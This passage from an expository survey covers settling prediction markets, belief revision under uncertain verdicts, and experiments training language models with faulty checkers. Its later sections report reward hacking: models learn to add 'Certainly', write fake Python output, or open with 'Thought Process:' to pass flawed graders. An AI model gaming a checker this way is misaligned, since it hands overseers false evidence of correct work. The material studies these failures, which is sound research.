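Truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning that no arbiter gains by lying if the others are honest. This requires that arbiters report without seeing one another's answers, that their evidence is positively correlated, and that whoever sets the payments knows μ₀ and μ₁. The amount each arbiter can bet must also be limited. Freeman and colleagues suggest assigning arbiters after trading closes, so that nobody can buy a large number of shares in a market they know they will help settle.

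But dishonest equilibria remain. If all ten arbiters always report "yes", they always agree, and each earns $62.50 instead of about $56. An arbiter who deviates earns nothing from the comparison. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a 2014 experiment in which participants in a repeated game were paid for agreement and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A comparison group that received a fixed payment was more truthful. The game made collusion easy and honesty took no effort, so fixed payments may do less well where people have to work to find the answer.

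### Markets that settle on their own price

Some questions never get a verdict, such as whether a policy that nobody tried would have worked. A self-resolving market pays traders according to a later price in the market itself. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one in which traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market ends with some small, fixed probability. If the last trader reports r, a trader who moved the forecast from q to q′ receives

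r ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q))

A trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 units if the last report, r, is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. In an ordinary market with this scoring rule, r would be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

A trader can profit by misleading the person whose report determines the payment. Suppose the forecast is 50%, and the first trader's private evidence could move it to either 49% or 99%. The evidence supports 49%, but the trader reports 99%. If the last trader comes next, knows almost nothing and believes the report, the last forecast will also be about 99%. The first trader then earns about 0.64 units by lying, but would have earned almost nothing by reporting 49%.

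Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by paying the last k traders a flat fee. Every other trader is then followed by at least k more, whose evidence mostly removes the effect of a lie by the end. If each trader's evidence points to "yes" or "no" and is right 70% of the time, their formula gives k = 6. If evidence is equally informative but comes in finer grades, small exaggerations are harder to deter. Grades a tenth as far apart would raise k to 59.

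They prove that truth-telling is an equilibrium under five assumptions.

- All traders are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about one another.
- They start from the same prior probabilities.
- Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so that others can infer a trader's evidence from the report.
- Traders' evidence is independent given the truth.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and no piece of evidence is overwhelming.

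Independence fails if traders rely on the same mistaken source, and no later verdict would expose the mistake. The first assumption excludes traders who want a particular price for outside reasons, for example because a government will act on it. Anyone who knows the truth can bet against such a trader in an ordinary market and wait for the verdict, but in a self-resolving market the bet pays only if later traders also correct the price.

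Uninformative equilibria remain here as well. If everyone expects all later traders to report 50%, nobody gains by reporting anything else. But traders who repeat the previous forecast earn zero, which is less than they would expect from the truthful equilibrium. The problem is worse in a variant that scores each trader against the trader a fixed, even number of steps later. Traders can then earn unlimited payments by alternating between 0% and 100%, because each report contradicts the previous one and agrees with the one that determines its payment.

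A simpler kind of self-resolving market pays the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, discuss the worry that such a market would turn into John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, where people try to guess what average opinion will expect average opinion to be. They answer that traders need something to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing they can all be expected to notice. Traders would therefore take the question at face value and bet as in an ordinary market. Their experiment had only six participants, too few for a statistical test.

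A larger experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that the two kinds of market were practically equal in accuracy. Participants traded with play money on the share of black balls in an urn, after seeing some of the balls drawn. But Lehmann points out that very few of them passed the test of whether they understood the rules. They may not have realised that payouts in the self-resolving market would not depend on the urn's contents, in which case they had no reason to trade differently.

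Lehmann also reviews a 2012 experiment with 78 participants, in which three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one. On yes-or-no questions, the self-resolving markets did no better than chance. The participants may have known too little for any market to produce a good forecast.

The replication market for Many Labs 2 also paid out at its closing prices, because the replications took much longer than planned. But its traders had expected the replications to settle their bets, so its success is not evidence that self-resolving markets work. Neither experiment tested the scoring rule of Srinivasan and colleagues. They also don't show how traders would behave once they understood that only the price mattered and had time to learn from it, as the participants who colluded in the 2014 game did.

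## Verdicts as uncertain evidence that can be revised

Every market described so far ends a bet with a final payout. A verdict could instead move the price of a claim to, say, 90 cents, and the price could move again when better evidence arrives. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who denied that evidence has to be certain, worked out how such a change should affect other beliefs.

### Two ways to apply an uncertain verdict

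Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working. A related drug has an 80% chance of working if the first one does and a 30% chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance is 55%. A trial then raises the probability that the first drug works to 90%. If the trial is evidence about the related drug only because it is evidence about the first, the 80% and 30% don't change, and the related drug's probability of working becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%.

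This is a Jeffrey shift. It moves the probability of a proposition E to a value x short of certainty and keeps all probabilities conditional on E and on "not E" fixed, a requirement called rigidity. The new probability of any other proposition A is

x · P(A given E) + (1 − x) · P(A given not E)

When x = 1, this is ordinary conditioning, and the related drug would reach 80%.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl favoured another method, virtual evidence, which specifies a verdict's strength instead of the claim's final probability. The strength is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The learner multiplies the claim's odds by this ratio. Normally the ratio belongs to a proposition, such as "the laboratory reported success", but virtual evidence supplies the ratio without stating a proposition. Starting from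 50%, a ratio of 9:1 has the same effect as a Jeffrey shift to 90%, but from other starting points the two methods give different results.

| Probability before | After a Jeffrey shift to 90% | After virtual evidence of 9:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |
| 95% | 90% | 99.4% |

Jacobs, in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, interprets Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's as improving it. Pearl's rule, which uses virtual evidence, is the right choice for a labeller with a known noise rate of 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9:1, which raises a belief of 80% to 97%, exactly as conditioning on the labeller's report does. Jeffrey's rule suits a verdict that already takes the earlier evidence into account, such as the estimate of an expert who has read every previous trial. Treating that estimate as a likelihood ratio would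 count the earlier trials twice.

*Superconditioning* (2024) represents uncertain updates as ordinary conditioning in a more fine-grained space of possibilities. For the drug, we can add a sentence that is nine times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't, and then condition on it. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that this is possible exactly when no event's probability rises by more than some fixed factor. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, stress that many updates don't meet this condition. With finitely many possibilities, however, an update fails to meet it only if it gives positive probability to something that previously had probability 0. In simple cases, an uncertain verdict on a claim and a certain report about it can therefore produce the same beliefs.

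### When the order matters

Suppose a drug has a 40% chance of working in both adults and children, a 40% chance of working in neither, and a 10% chance of working in each group alone. A trial in adults and a trial in children both succeed. We can treat each success as a Jeffrey shift that sets the probability that the drug works in that group to 80%, or as virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4:1.

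| Updates | Works in adults | Works in children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Jeffrey shifts, adults first | 85% | 80% |
| Jeffrey shifts, children first | 80% | 85% |
| Virtual evidence, either order | 89% | 89% |

Because the claims are correlated, the first Jeffrey shift also raises the other claim's probability from 50% to 68%. The second shift then only has to raise it from 68% to 80%, which takes a ratio of less than 2:1, so the later trial counts for less. With virtual evidence, each trial multiplies the odds by its full 4:1 ratio, and the order doesn't matter. The order also doesn't matter for Jeffrey shifts on independent claims.

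If two verdicts concern the same claim, the later Jeffrey shift replaces the earlier one, so a shift to 90% followed by one to 70% leaves the claim at 70%. If the verdicts were treated as virtual evidence with likelihood ratios of 9:1 and 7:3, they would combine to 21:1 and raise a probability of 50% to about 95%. Replacement is correct if the second verdict corrects the first, but it discards evidence if the second comes from an independent laboratory.

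A learner can reverse either kind of update. If a trial turns out to be fraudulent, the learner can cancel its 9:1 ratio by multiplying the odds by 1:9. Certainty can't be reversed this way because it corresponds to infinite odds, which no finite ratio can reduce.

### What else a verdict changes

A verdict can also change how much we trust its source, and then a Jeffrey shift on the claim alone gives the wrong answer. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* makes this point about Jeffrey's example of a cloth glimpsed in dim light. We have to update on possibilities that cover the cloth's colour, the lighting, the observer's eyesight and whether the observer is dreaming.

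The instrument had a 90% chance of working before it reported success for a claim with a probability of 1%. Conditioning on the report raised the claim's probability to about 16% and lowered the probability that the instrument worked to about 15%. A Jeffrey shift of the claim to 16% would have left the instrument's probability at 90%, because the two were independent beforehand. To get both right, we would have to shift the probabilities of all four combinations of working or broken instrument and true or false claim. But we would have to supply those four new probabilities ourselves, which leaves nothing for the rule to calculate.

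How information arrives can matter even when the information is certain. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) imagines two people behind a curtain who each toss a coin. If a sign announces only that at least one coin landed heads, the chance that both did is 1/3. If an observer sees one coin land heads but can't tell whose it is, the chance is 1/2. In both cases the observer learns that at least one coin landed heads. Yablo proposes a rule that also accounts for how the statement came to be true, though he grants that a Bayesian could condition on a fuller description of the evidence instead. Like the sign, a deductive process that asserts "A or B" conveys only that at least one of them is true.

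### Coherence from one day to the next

If a verdict can move a price anywhere, we need a way to tell sensible movements from arbitrary ones. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, starts from the requirement that nobody in a market can make a riskless profit by trading today and again tomorrow. Suppose that an apple costs $1 and an orange $3 today, and that tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow the trader can sell one apple for at least $1, which is enough to buy the orange. Such profits are impossible only if today's prices are a weighted combination of tomorrow's possible prices, with no negative weights.

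Skyrms then adds bets on tomorrow's price. One ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's price of a claim is 70 cents. Another pays $1 if that happens and the claim is also true. If tomorrow's price is 70 cents, the first ticket will be worth $1 and the second 70 cents. Otherwise, both will be worthless. The second ticket must therefore cost 70% as much as the first today, which means that today's probability for the claim, conditional on tomorrow's being 70%, must also be 70%. Averaging over tomorrow's possible prices gives the martingale property, that today's price equals the expected price tomorrow. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) supports the same principle with an argument from the value of information.

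Rigid Jeffrey shifts can violate this property. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, argues that they aren't always safe, even when the observations aren't misleading. For example, suppose that either 90% or 70% of the balls in an urn are red, with equal probability, and an observer glimpses one ball after another in dim light. A red ball leaves the observer 60% sure it was red, and any other ball leaves the observer 60% sure it wasn't.

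Before each draw, the observer gives red a probability of at least 70%. Afterwards the probability is 60% or 40%, so every glimpse lowers the probability of red and counts as evidence against the 90% urn. After 50 glimpses, that urn has a probability below 1%, even if every ball was red. A trader could sell the observer a $1 bet that the next ball is red for at least 70 cents before each draw, then buy it back afterwards for at most 60. Treating each glimpse as virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3:2 solves the problem. The probability of red would then go from 80% to either 86% or 73%, and the average of these, weighted by how likely each is, is still 80%.

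A price that satisfies the martingale property also converges, for much the same reason that a logical inductor's prices do. Suppose a trader repeatedly buys one share at 40 cents or less and sells it at 60 cents or more. Each round gains at least 20 cents, and a share left unsold at the end loses at most 40. No trader can profit on average from a martingale, so this trader completes at most two rounds on average. The same argument applies to any other pair of prices, so the price can't swing between two levels forever.

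This result has two limitations. First, Skyrms assumes that all bets are settled in the end, on a "Judgment Day", because otherwise nothing forces the prices of claims to obey the laws of probability. Second, the average is calculated using the reasoner's own probabilities, which may be wrong. The Bayesian who considered only coins biased one way or the other satisfied the martingale property and was certain of converging, but kept switching between the two hypotheses when the coin was fair.

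The standard proof also allows infinitely many bets at once. According to Skyrms, Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) recovered a version of the result with finitely many bets at each time.

### Whether two learners come to agree

Convergence doesn't imply agreement, because two learners can settle on different values. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two Bayesians will come to agree if their priors are suitably related and they condition on the same growing body of evidence, which both treat as certain. Let P and Q be their priors, and suppose that Q gives probability 0 to every event that P does. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the largest difference between their updated probabilities, across all events, shrinks to zero.

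The condition on the priors matters. Suppose one person thinks a coin's probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and another gives equal probability to 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The first is certain that they will come to agree, but the second is only two-thirds sure, because if the coin is fair, the first person's beliefs will never converge.

The theorem, as Stewart and Nielsen state it, also assumes that the evidence eventually determines every proposition under discussion. It therefore doesn't contradict Acemoglu and colleagues, whose two observers disagreed forever about a state of the world that no number of signals could determine.

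Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extends Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to evidence that is uncertain but solid. Evidence is solid when everyone assigns the same new probabilities to the evidence propositions, whatever they believed before. Suppose two doctors see blurred photographs of patients' test results and always agree on how probable each possible record of results is. They may still disagree about what a given record implies, but by the original theorem that disagreement is small for long records. Each doctor's opinion is an average of what the possible records imply, weighted by the probabilities they agree on, so their opinions also grow closer as the records get longer.

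Huttegger's proof also requires the shared probabilities to satisfy the martingale property. And they must not become concentrated on records that the doctors initially considered almost impossible, because the doctors may still disagree strongly about what those records imply. Under these conditions the doctors' opinions also converge, though not necessarily to certainty. If the first photograph never becomes clearer, both may remain 80% sure forever that the first patient tested positive. Stewart and Nielsen extend these results to a panel with finitely many members and all weighted averages of their opinions.

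Agreement generally fails when the evidence is fluid, meaning that the new probabilities depend on what each person believed before. Virtual evidence, which Huttegger calls a Field shift after the philosopher Hartry Field, is fluid in this sense. Suppose two people start at 10% and 90% and receive a series of verdicts with ratios of 3, √3, ⁴√3 and so on, each the square root of the one before. The combined ratio never exceeds 9:1, so the first person never gets above 50%, while the second approaches 99%. If the ratios didn't shrink toward 1, both would approach certainty.

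Jeffrey shifts to shared values can therefore bring people's beliefs together, but the result may depend on the order of the shifts. Virtual evidence avoids this problem, though it can leave people's original disagreement in place.

### Judges who trade

A market can also represent uncertain verdicts. A judge can be modeled as a trader with unlimited money who isn't trying to make a profit. Declaring a claim true amounts to offering $1 for every share of it, and declaring it false amounts to selling shares at any price above zero. A deductive process is a trader of this kind that never reverses a trade.

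A judge can be made softer by having it hold the price at 90 cents instead of $1, or by limiting its budget. Evidence and prediction then become harder to tell apart, because a trader who buys because of an observation and one who buys because of a forecast both push the price up.

Suppose a judge wrongly believes that a claim is true and has $900 to spend on keeping the claim's price at 90 cents. Traders who know that the claim is false can sell the judge 1,000 shares before its money runs out. They receive 90 cents for each share and will owe at most a dollar on it, so they need only $100 of their own. Once the judge has spent its money, the price can fall. A judge with unlimited money could hold the price at 90 cents forever.

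A judge with limited money loses influence over a series of claims if a more reliable source later settles the bets. Suppose each participant splits their money between "true" and "false" shares in proportion to the probability they give the claim. The price of a "true" share is then the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. Suppose also that a judge who starts with 75% of the money gives each of three false claims a probability of 90%, while everyone else gives 10%.

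| Claim | Judge's share of the money before | Price | Judge's share after settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 70 cents | 25% |
| Second | 25% | 30 cents | 3.6% |
| Third | 3.6% | 13 cents | 0.4% |

If nothing ever settles these claims, no money changes hands and the price stays at 70 cents. The other traders could profit from a fall in the price only if somebody else changed their mind, as in a self-resolving market. Limited wealth therefore makes a judge's errors correctable only if there is another source of correction.

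Nobody seems to have proved a general convergence theorem for markets with judges of this kind. But we can add a computable judge with a fixed budget to the TradingFirm in Garrabrant and colleagues' construction, provided that its trades vary continuously with the prices. MarketMaker still keeps the firm's total gain below $1, and the judge can't lose more than its budget, so no other trader can make unlimited profits, and prices converge as before. But the judge can change the limiting prices only of claims that the deductive process never settles, and those prices already depended on the traders' starting weights.

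A deductive process can safely have unlimited wealth because it never reverses a verdict, so it only moves money from losers to winners. If a judge with unlimited wealth keeps reversing its verdict on a sentence, a trader can buy shares at zero whenever the verdict is "false" and sell them for $1 whenever it is "true". Two judges with unlimited wealth can also conflict over prices. For example, one might guarantee every simple sentence a price of at least 5 cents. If the deductive process then refutes one of these sentences and sells it for nothing, anyone can buy unlimited shares from the deductive process and resell them to the other judge for a profit of at least 5 cents each.

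### Feedback whose meaning can change

A similar problem arises in training AI systems on human feedback. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* assumes that all feedback about what a system should do is open to doubt. It proposes that people should be able to say how sure they are of their feedback. It also proposes that the learner should be able to reinterpret feedback, because people have systematic biases and the learner may later find that a verdict didn't mean what it seemed to mean.

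Virtual evidence meets the first requirement but not the second. Suppose a rater approves an elaborate answer, and the learner treats the approval as 9:1 evidence that the answer is correct, raising its probability from 50% to 90%. The learner then discovers that this rater approves 90% of elaborate answers whether or not they are correct. The approval was therefore no evidence of correctness, and the probability should return to 50%. But if the learner kept only the updated probability, it can't tell which beliefs to correct. It also needs a record that this rater approved this answer, which is a report sentence. Settling reports for certain therefore makes it easier to revise the claims.

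The learner also needs to discover the bias. It might receive feedback on how it interprets feedback, but that feedback needs interpreting too, and so on without end. Because people can comment on only a few of these levels, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* proposes that a system learn at all of them at once and apply what it learns at one level to the others. An early design for such a learner used a fixed rule to translate each piece of feedback into a change of probabilities, so the learner could not fully reinterpret feedback.

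One objection is that the learner still needs some fixed way to interpret feedback. If it can reinterpret anything, it may explain away the corrections meant to stop it from misreading people. And if two interpretations fit all the feedback equally well, the learner can choose between them only by relying on its starting assumptions. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* concedes that some assumptions are unavoidable.

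Adding levels doesn't answer this objection, because error rates that can't be determined from the verdicts remain undetermined however many levels there are. But the assumptions can be weaker than "every verdict is correct". For instance, assuming that two versions of an answer have the same content was enough to measure a judge's preference for elaborate answers.

### Which proofs need permanent verdicts

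Revisable verdicts protect a learner from the worst consequence of a mistake, which is a contradiction that leaves no plausible world. But several proofs about the inductor rely on excluded worlds staying excluded.

The trader who bought "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day was $50 ahead in every plausible world by day 100. If the process then withdrew the sentence, worlds in which it is false would become plausible again, and the trader would be $50 behind in those worlds. A later withdrawal could cause a larger loss.

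The inductor's construction has the same weakness, because the Budgeter checks only the worlds that are plausible at the time. If excluded worlds can return, a trader may turn out to have lost far more than its budget in one of them. These losses could offset another trader's unlimited gains, so the limit on the firm's total gain would no longer rule out exploitation of the market. The Budgeter could guard against this by counting every world that respects the logical connectives, whatever the source has asserted. But then no verdict would ever free up a trader's money, and the market would learn nothing from the verdicts.

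If there is a market that no trader can exploit, the argument for convergence still holds, because the trader in that argument takes all its profit in cash. Under the same condition, limit coherence still holds for any theorem that the source eventually asserts and never again withdraws, because a trader can start buying after the last reversal.

Provability induction fares worse because its trader has to detect when a share has settled before it can reinvest the money in the next one. If any verdict might still be withdrawn, every share remains at risk, and the trader's possible losses grow with each purchase.

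A deadline for revisions solves this problem. Suppose a laboratory may withdraw a result for up to a year, after which the result is final. The deductive process can wait until the year is over before asserting the result, and provisional results can move prices in the meantime. The proof of provability induction then works again, since it allows any delay before settlement. But any error not found within the year becomes permanent.

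## Experiments on AI models trained with wrong verdicts

Researchers have tested several of these distinctions by knowingly training language models on wrong verdicts. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several answers to a problem, a checker passes or fails each one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed. Some checkers compare the final result with an answer key, some run the model's program on test cases, and others are themselves language models.

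In these experiments, the checker is the settlement source and the reward is the payout. The checker can pass a wrong answer (a false pass) or fail a correct one (a false failure). A trader can only bet on the claims it is given, but a model writes the answers that the checker judges. If some kind of wrong answer always passes, the model can learn to write more answers of that kind.

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem. The score is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers pass, those four score +1 and the rest −1. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

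### Random flips

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that solved 12.8% of a set of Python problems before training. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 other problems and reversed each verdict with a fixed probability, whatever the answer looked like. The table gives accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. In the table, a is the rate at which correct answers fail and b is the rate at which wrong ones pass.

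| False failures (a) | False passes (b) | 1 − a − b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when 1 − a − b was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and lost almost all its ability when it was negative. In the researchers' idealised analysis, noise slows learning to about 1 − a − b times its noise-free speed but doesn't change the final result. If 1 − a − b were 0.5, training would take about twice as long. Angluin and Laird's bound would require four times as many examples, because it accounts for sampling error, while the idealised analysis follows only the average update.

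### Why studies disagree about harmless noise

For *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the verdicts on all of the model's answers to a random 40% of questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, still rose from about 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every verdict was correct. When they reversed the verdicts for 50% of questions, training failed.

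Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong answer keys and came to the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared several patterns of random error on Qwen3 8B in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using Python problems with three tests each.

| Study | Wrong verdicts | Points lost |
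|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All answers to 40% of questions | 3.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues | All answers to 10% of questions | 0.9 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of answers, chosen separately | 3.6 |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% of answer keys wrong | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang | All answer keys wrong | 9.8 |

The studies use different models and tests, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but differences in design explain much of the disagreement. Reversing all the verdicts on a question reverses the sign of every score in its group. If this happens to a fraction p of questions, the average update, before GRPO limits its size, is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At 40% noise, the update is a fifth as large but still in the right direction.

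Reversing single verdicts can do more damage than reversing all the verdicts on a question. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from them when all eight fail or all eight pass. But if only one passes by mistake, that answer scores about +2.6, more than twice what a correct answer scores in an evenly divided group. Lv and colleagues had reversed whole questions because they expected single reversals to matter little. The results from Plesner and colleagues suggest otherwise, though they ran this comparison only twice on Qwen3 8B.

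The results are also less certain than the paper's title might suggest. When the researchers reversed the verdicts on 20% of questions, the average loss was under 1 point, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

A wrong answer key is a systematic error because it rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model itself had produced, so it could easily repeat them, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. When half the keys were wrong, a correction that used the true noise rates didn't reliably help, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

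When every answer key is wrong, every correct answer is marked wrong, so 1 − a − b can't be positive. The model's first attempts were still better after training than before. They were about as good as those of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format, so formatting is probably most of what the model learned from the wrong keys.

The effect of wrong verdicts also depends on the model and the training settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise, although random flips at that rate should only slow learning. In another, independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, but part of that loss may come from training without the usual limit on update size.

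### Errors a model can learn to produce

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can always determine the correct answer. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. The table gives their accuracy afterwards.

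| Checker's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: half of correct answers fail | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Random: half of wrong answers pass | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Correct answers fail if they use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Wrong answers pass if within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Wrong answers pass if they contain "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Wrong answers pass if they contain "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

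With random errors, false passes hurt Qwen more and false failures hurt OLMo more. With systematic errors, false passes were much worse for both models. A false pass can reward a model without any correct arithmetic, but a model usually has to find another way to write a correct answer to avoid a false failure. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic still improved.

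When near misses passed, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50. All the scores in a group were then equal, so learning stopped. With "Certainly", the models began answers with the word, but the answers were still mostly correct. With "python", they wrote text that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output.

The damage depends on how common the rewarded behaviour is before training and whether it tends to appear in good answers. Before training, OLMo used the phrase "reason step by" in 12.8% of its answers and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Answers with either phrase were worse than average by about the same amount. Rewarding "reason step by" reduced accuracy to 2%, because the model began repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem. Rewarding "let me verify" left accuracy at 89%, because the model stopped using the phrase as it learned to answer correctly.

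A low error rate at the start doesn't make a checker safe. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the truth made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten largely repaired the stalled training runs, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one on every second step.

Checkers that researchers didn't deliberately corrupt can fail in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer "Thought Process:" 94% of the time because the language model judging it accepted such openings. With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In contrast, weak test suites for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The share of false passes didn't grow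 during training.

A model can also settle its own answers by majority vote, much as a self-resolving market settles on its own price. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse only when the researchers chose the problems carefully rather than at random.

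### What a finite run can test

*Rate or Fate?* predicts that every run with a positive 1 − a − b will end at the same accuracy. The noisy runs were still behind after 1,410 steps, and the researchers take no position on where those runs would have ended. Longer runs could make the prediction more or less plausible, but no finite run could prove or refute it, because accuracy could still change afterwards. The prediction also assumes that nothing holds the model near its starting point. Many training setups do this by penalising the model for moving away, and the theory then implies that noise changes the final accuracy as well.

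These experiments can't test the theorems about logical inductors, because the trained models aren't logical inductors. An inductor includes every efficient trader, so a trader with the right rule can still profit even if it has had little influence on prices for a long time. A trained model learns only from the answers it writes. After the "python" run, fewer than 1% of Qwen's answers were correct, so even a perfect checker would have rewarded few of them.

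Finite training runs can refute general claims, such as the claim that a checker with few initial errors is safe to train on. They can also measure by how much noise slows learning, which the theorems about inductors don't cover. But the measurements come from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

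### Gains from random rewards

The reliance on Qwen matters because some Qwen models improve even when the rewards contain no information. *Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Rewards that helped Qwen often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

The researchers attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A habit with a probability of 90% can fall no lower than 72% in one update, but the upper limit of 108% has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Random rewards push the habit up as often as down, but clipping cuts off more of the downward pushes, so the habit grows. Qwen's habit was to reason in Python-like code, which is associated with better maths results in this model. The frequency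 of this reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%.

Later studies suggest that memorisation explains much of the gain. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the Qwen model on new problems it couldn't have seen, and only correct rewards gave consistent improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the Qwen model's internal activity and found that training with uninformative rewards activates memorised answers. It found the same effect in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

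Neither explanation is settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the bias from clipping is too small to guide learning. Gupta and Joshi report that it also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. The two explanations could be partly compatible, since recalling a memorised answer is one of the habits that training might strengthen.

*Spurious Rewards* had also reported gains from answer keys that were supposed to be wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys and found that 16.4% were right. After they removed the correct ones, training on the remaining wrong keys gave 9 points less on MATH-500 than training with correct keys. This weakens the evidence that wrong keys are harmless, but it doesn't explain the gain from random rewards.

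### Errors in labels and answer keys

Audits have found many errors in data that researchers treat as correct. The table combines Zhu and Kang's findings with others from Gupta and Joshi's review.

| What the auditors checked | Errors found |
|---|---|
| 600 training examples from BIRD, a set of questions with database queries | 372 wrong (62%) |
| 498 test examples from BIRD | 161 corrected (32%) |
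| 226,000 maths answers that a checker had rejected | 38.5% were correct |
| Reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test | 11% wrong |
| Labels on reasoning steps in PRM800K, a maths dataset | about 20% wrong |

Zhu and Kang corrected the 372 BIRD examples and trained five models on each version. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected data. This is better evidence about real annotation errors than experiments with artificial noise, because the mistakes came from people who had misread ambiguous questions or databases.

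A strong model's answers can reveal errors in an answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions supplied by experts. The initial grading marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved correctly. The experts then rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

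The better the model, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that come from errors in the answer key. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of problems and the key on 5%, independently. If we set aside the rare problems where both are wrong, about 72% of the disagreements come from errors in the key. But rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal an error that the key and the model share. Chandra and colleagues designed problems whose answers are hard to guess, so the two should rarely share a wrong answer by chance. They also acknowledge that some experts used AI tools while preparing their solutions, which makes shared errors somewhat more likely.

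### Learning from a weaker labeller

A human labeller may know less than the model being trained. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied this situation with a weaker model in place of the human, a method called weak-to-strong training. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, they trained a model of about GPT-4's ability on labels from one of about GPT-2's ability. The student outperformed its labeller and recovered a substantial part of the gap between the labeller's accuracy and the accuracy the student would have reached with correct labels. If those accuracies were 60% and 80%, a student that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

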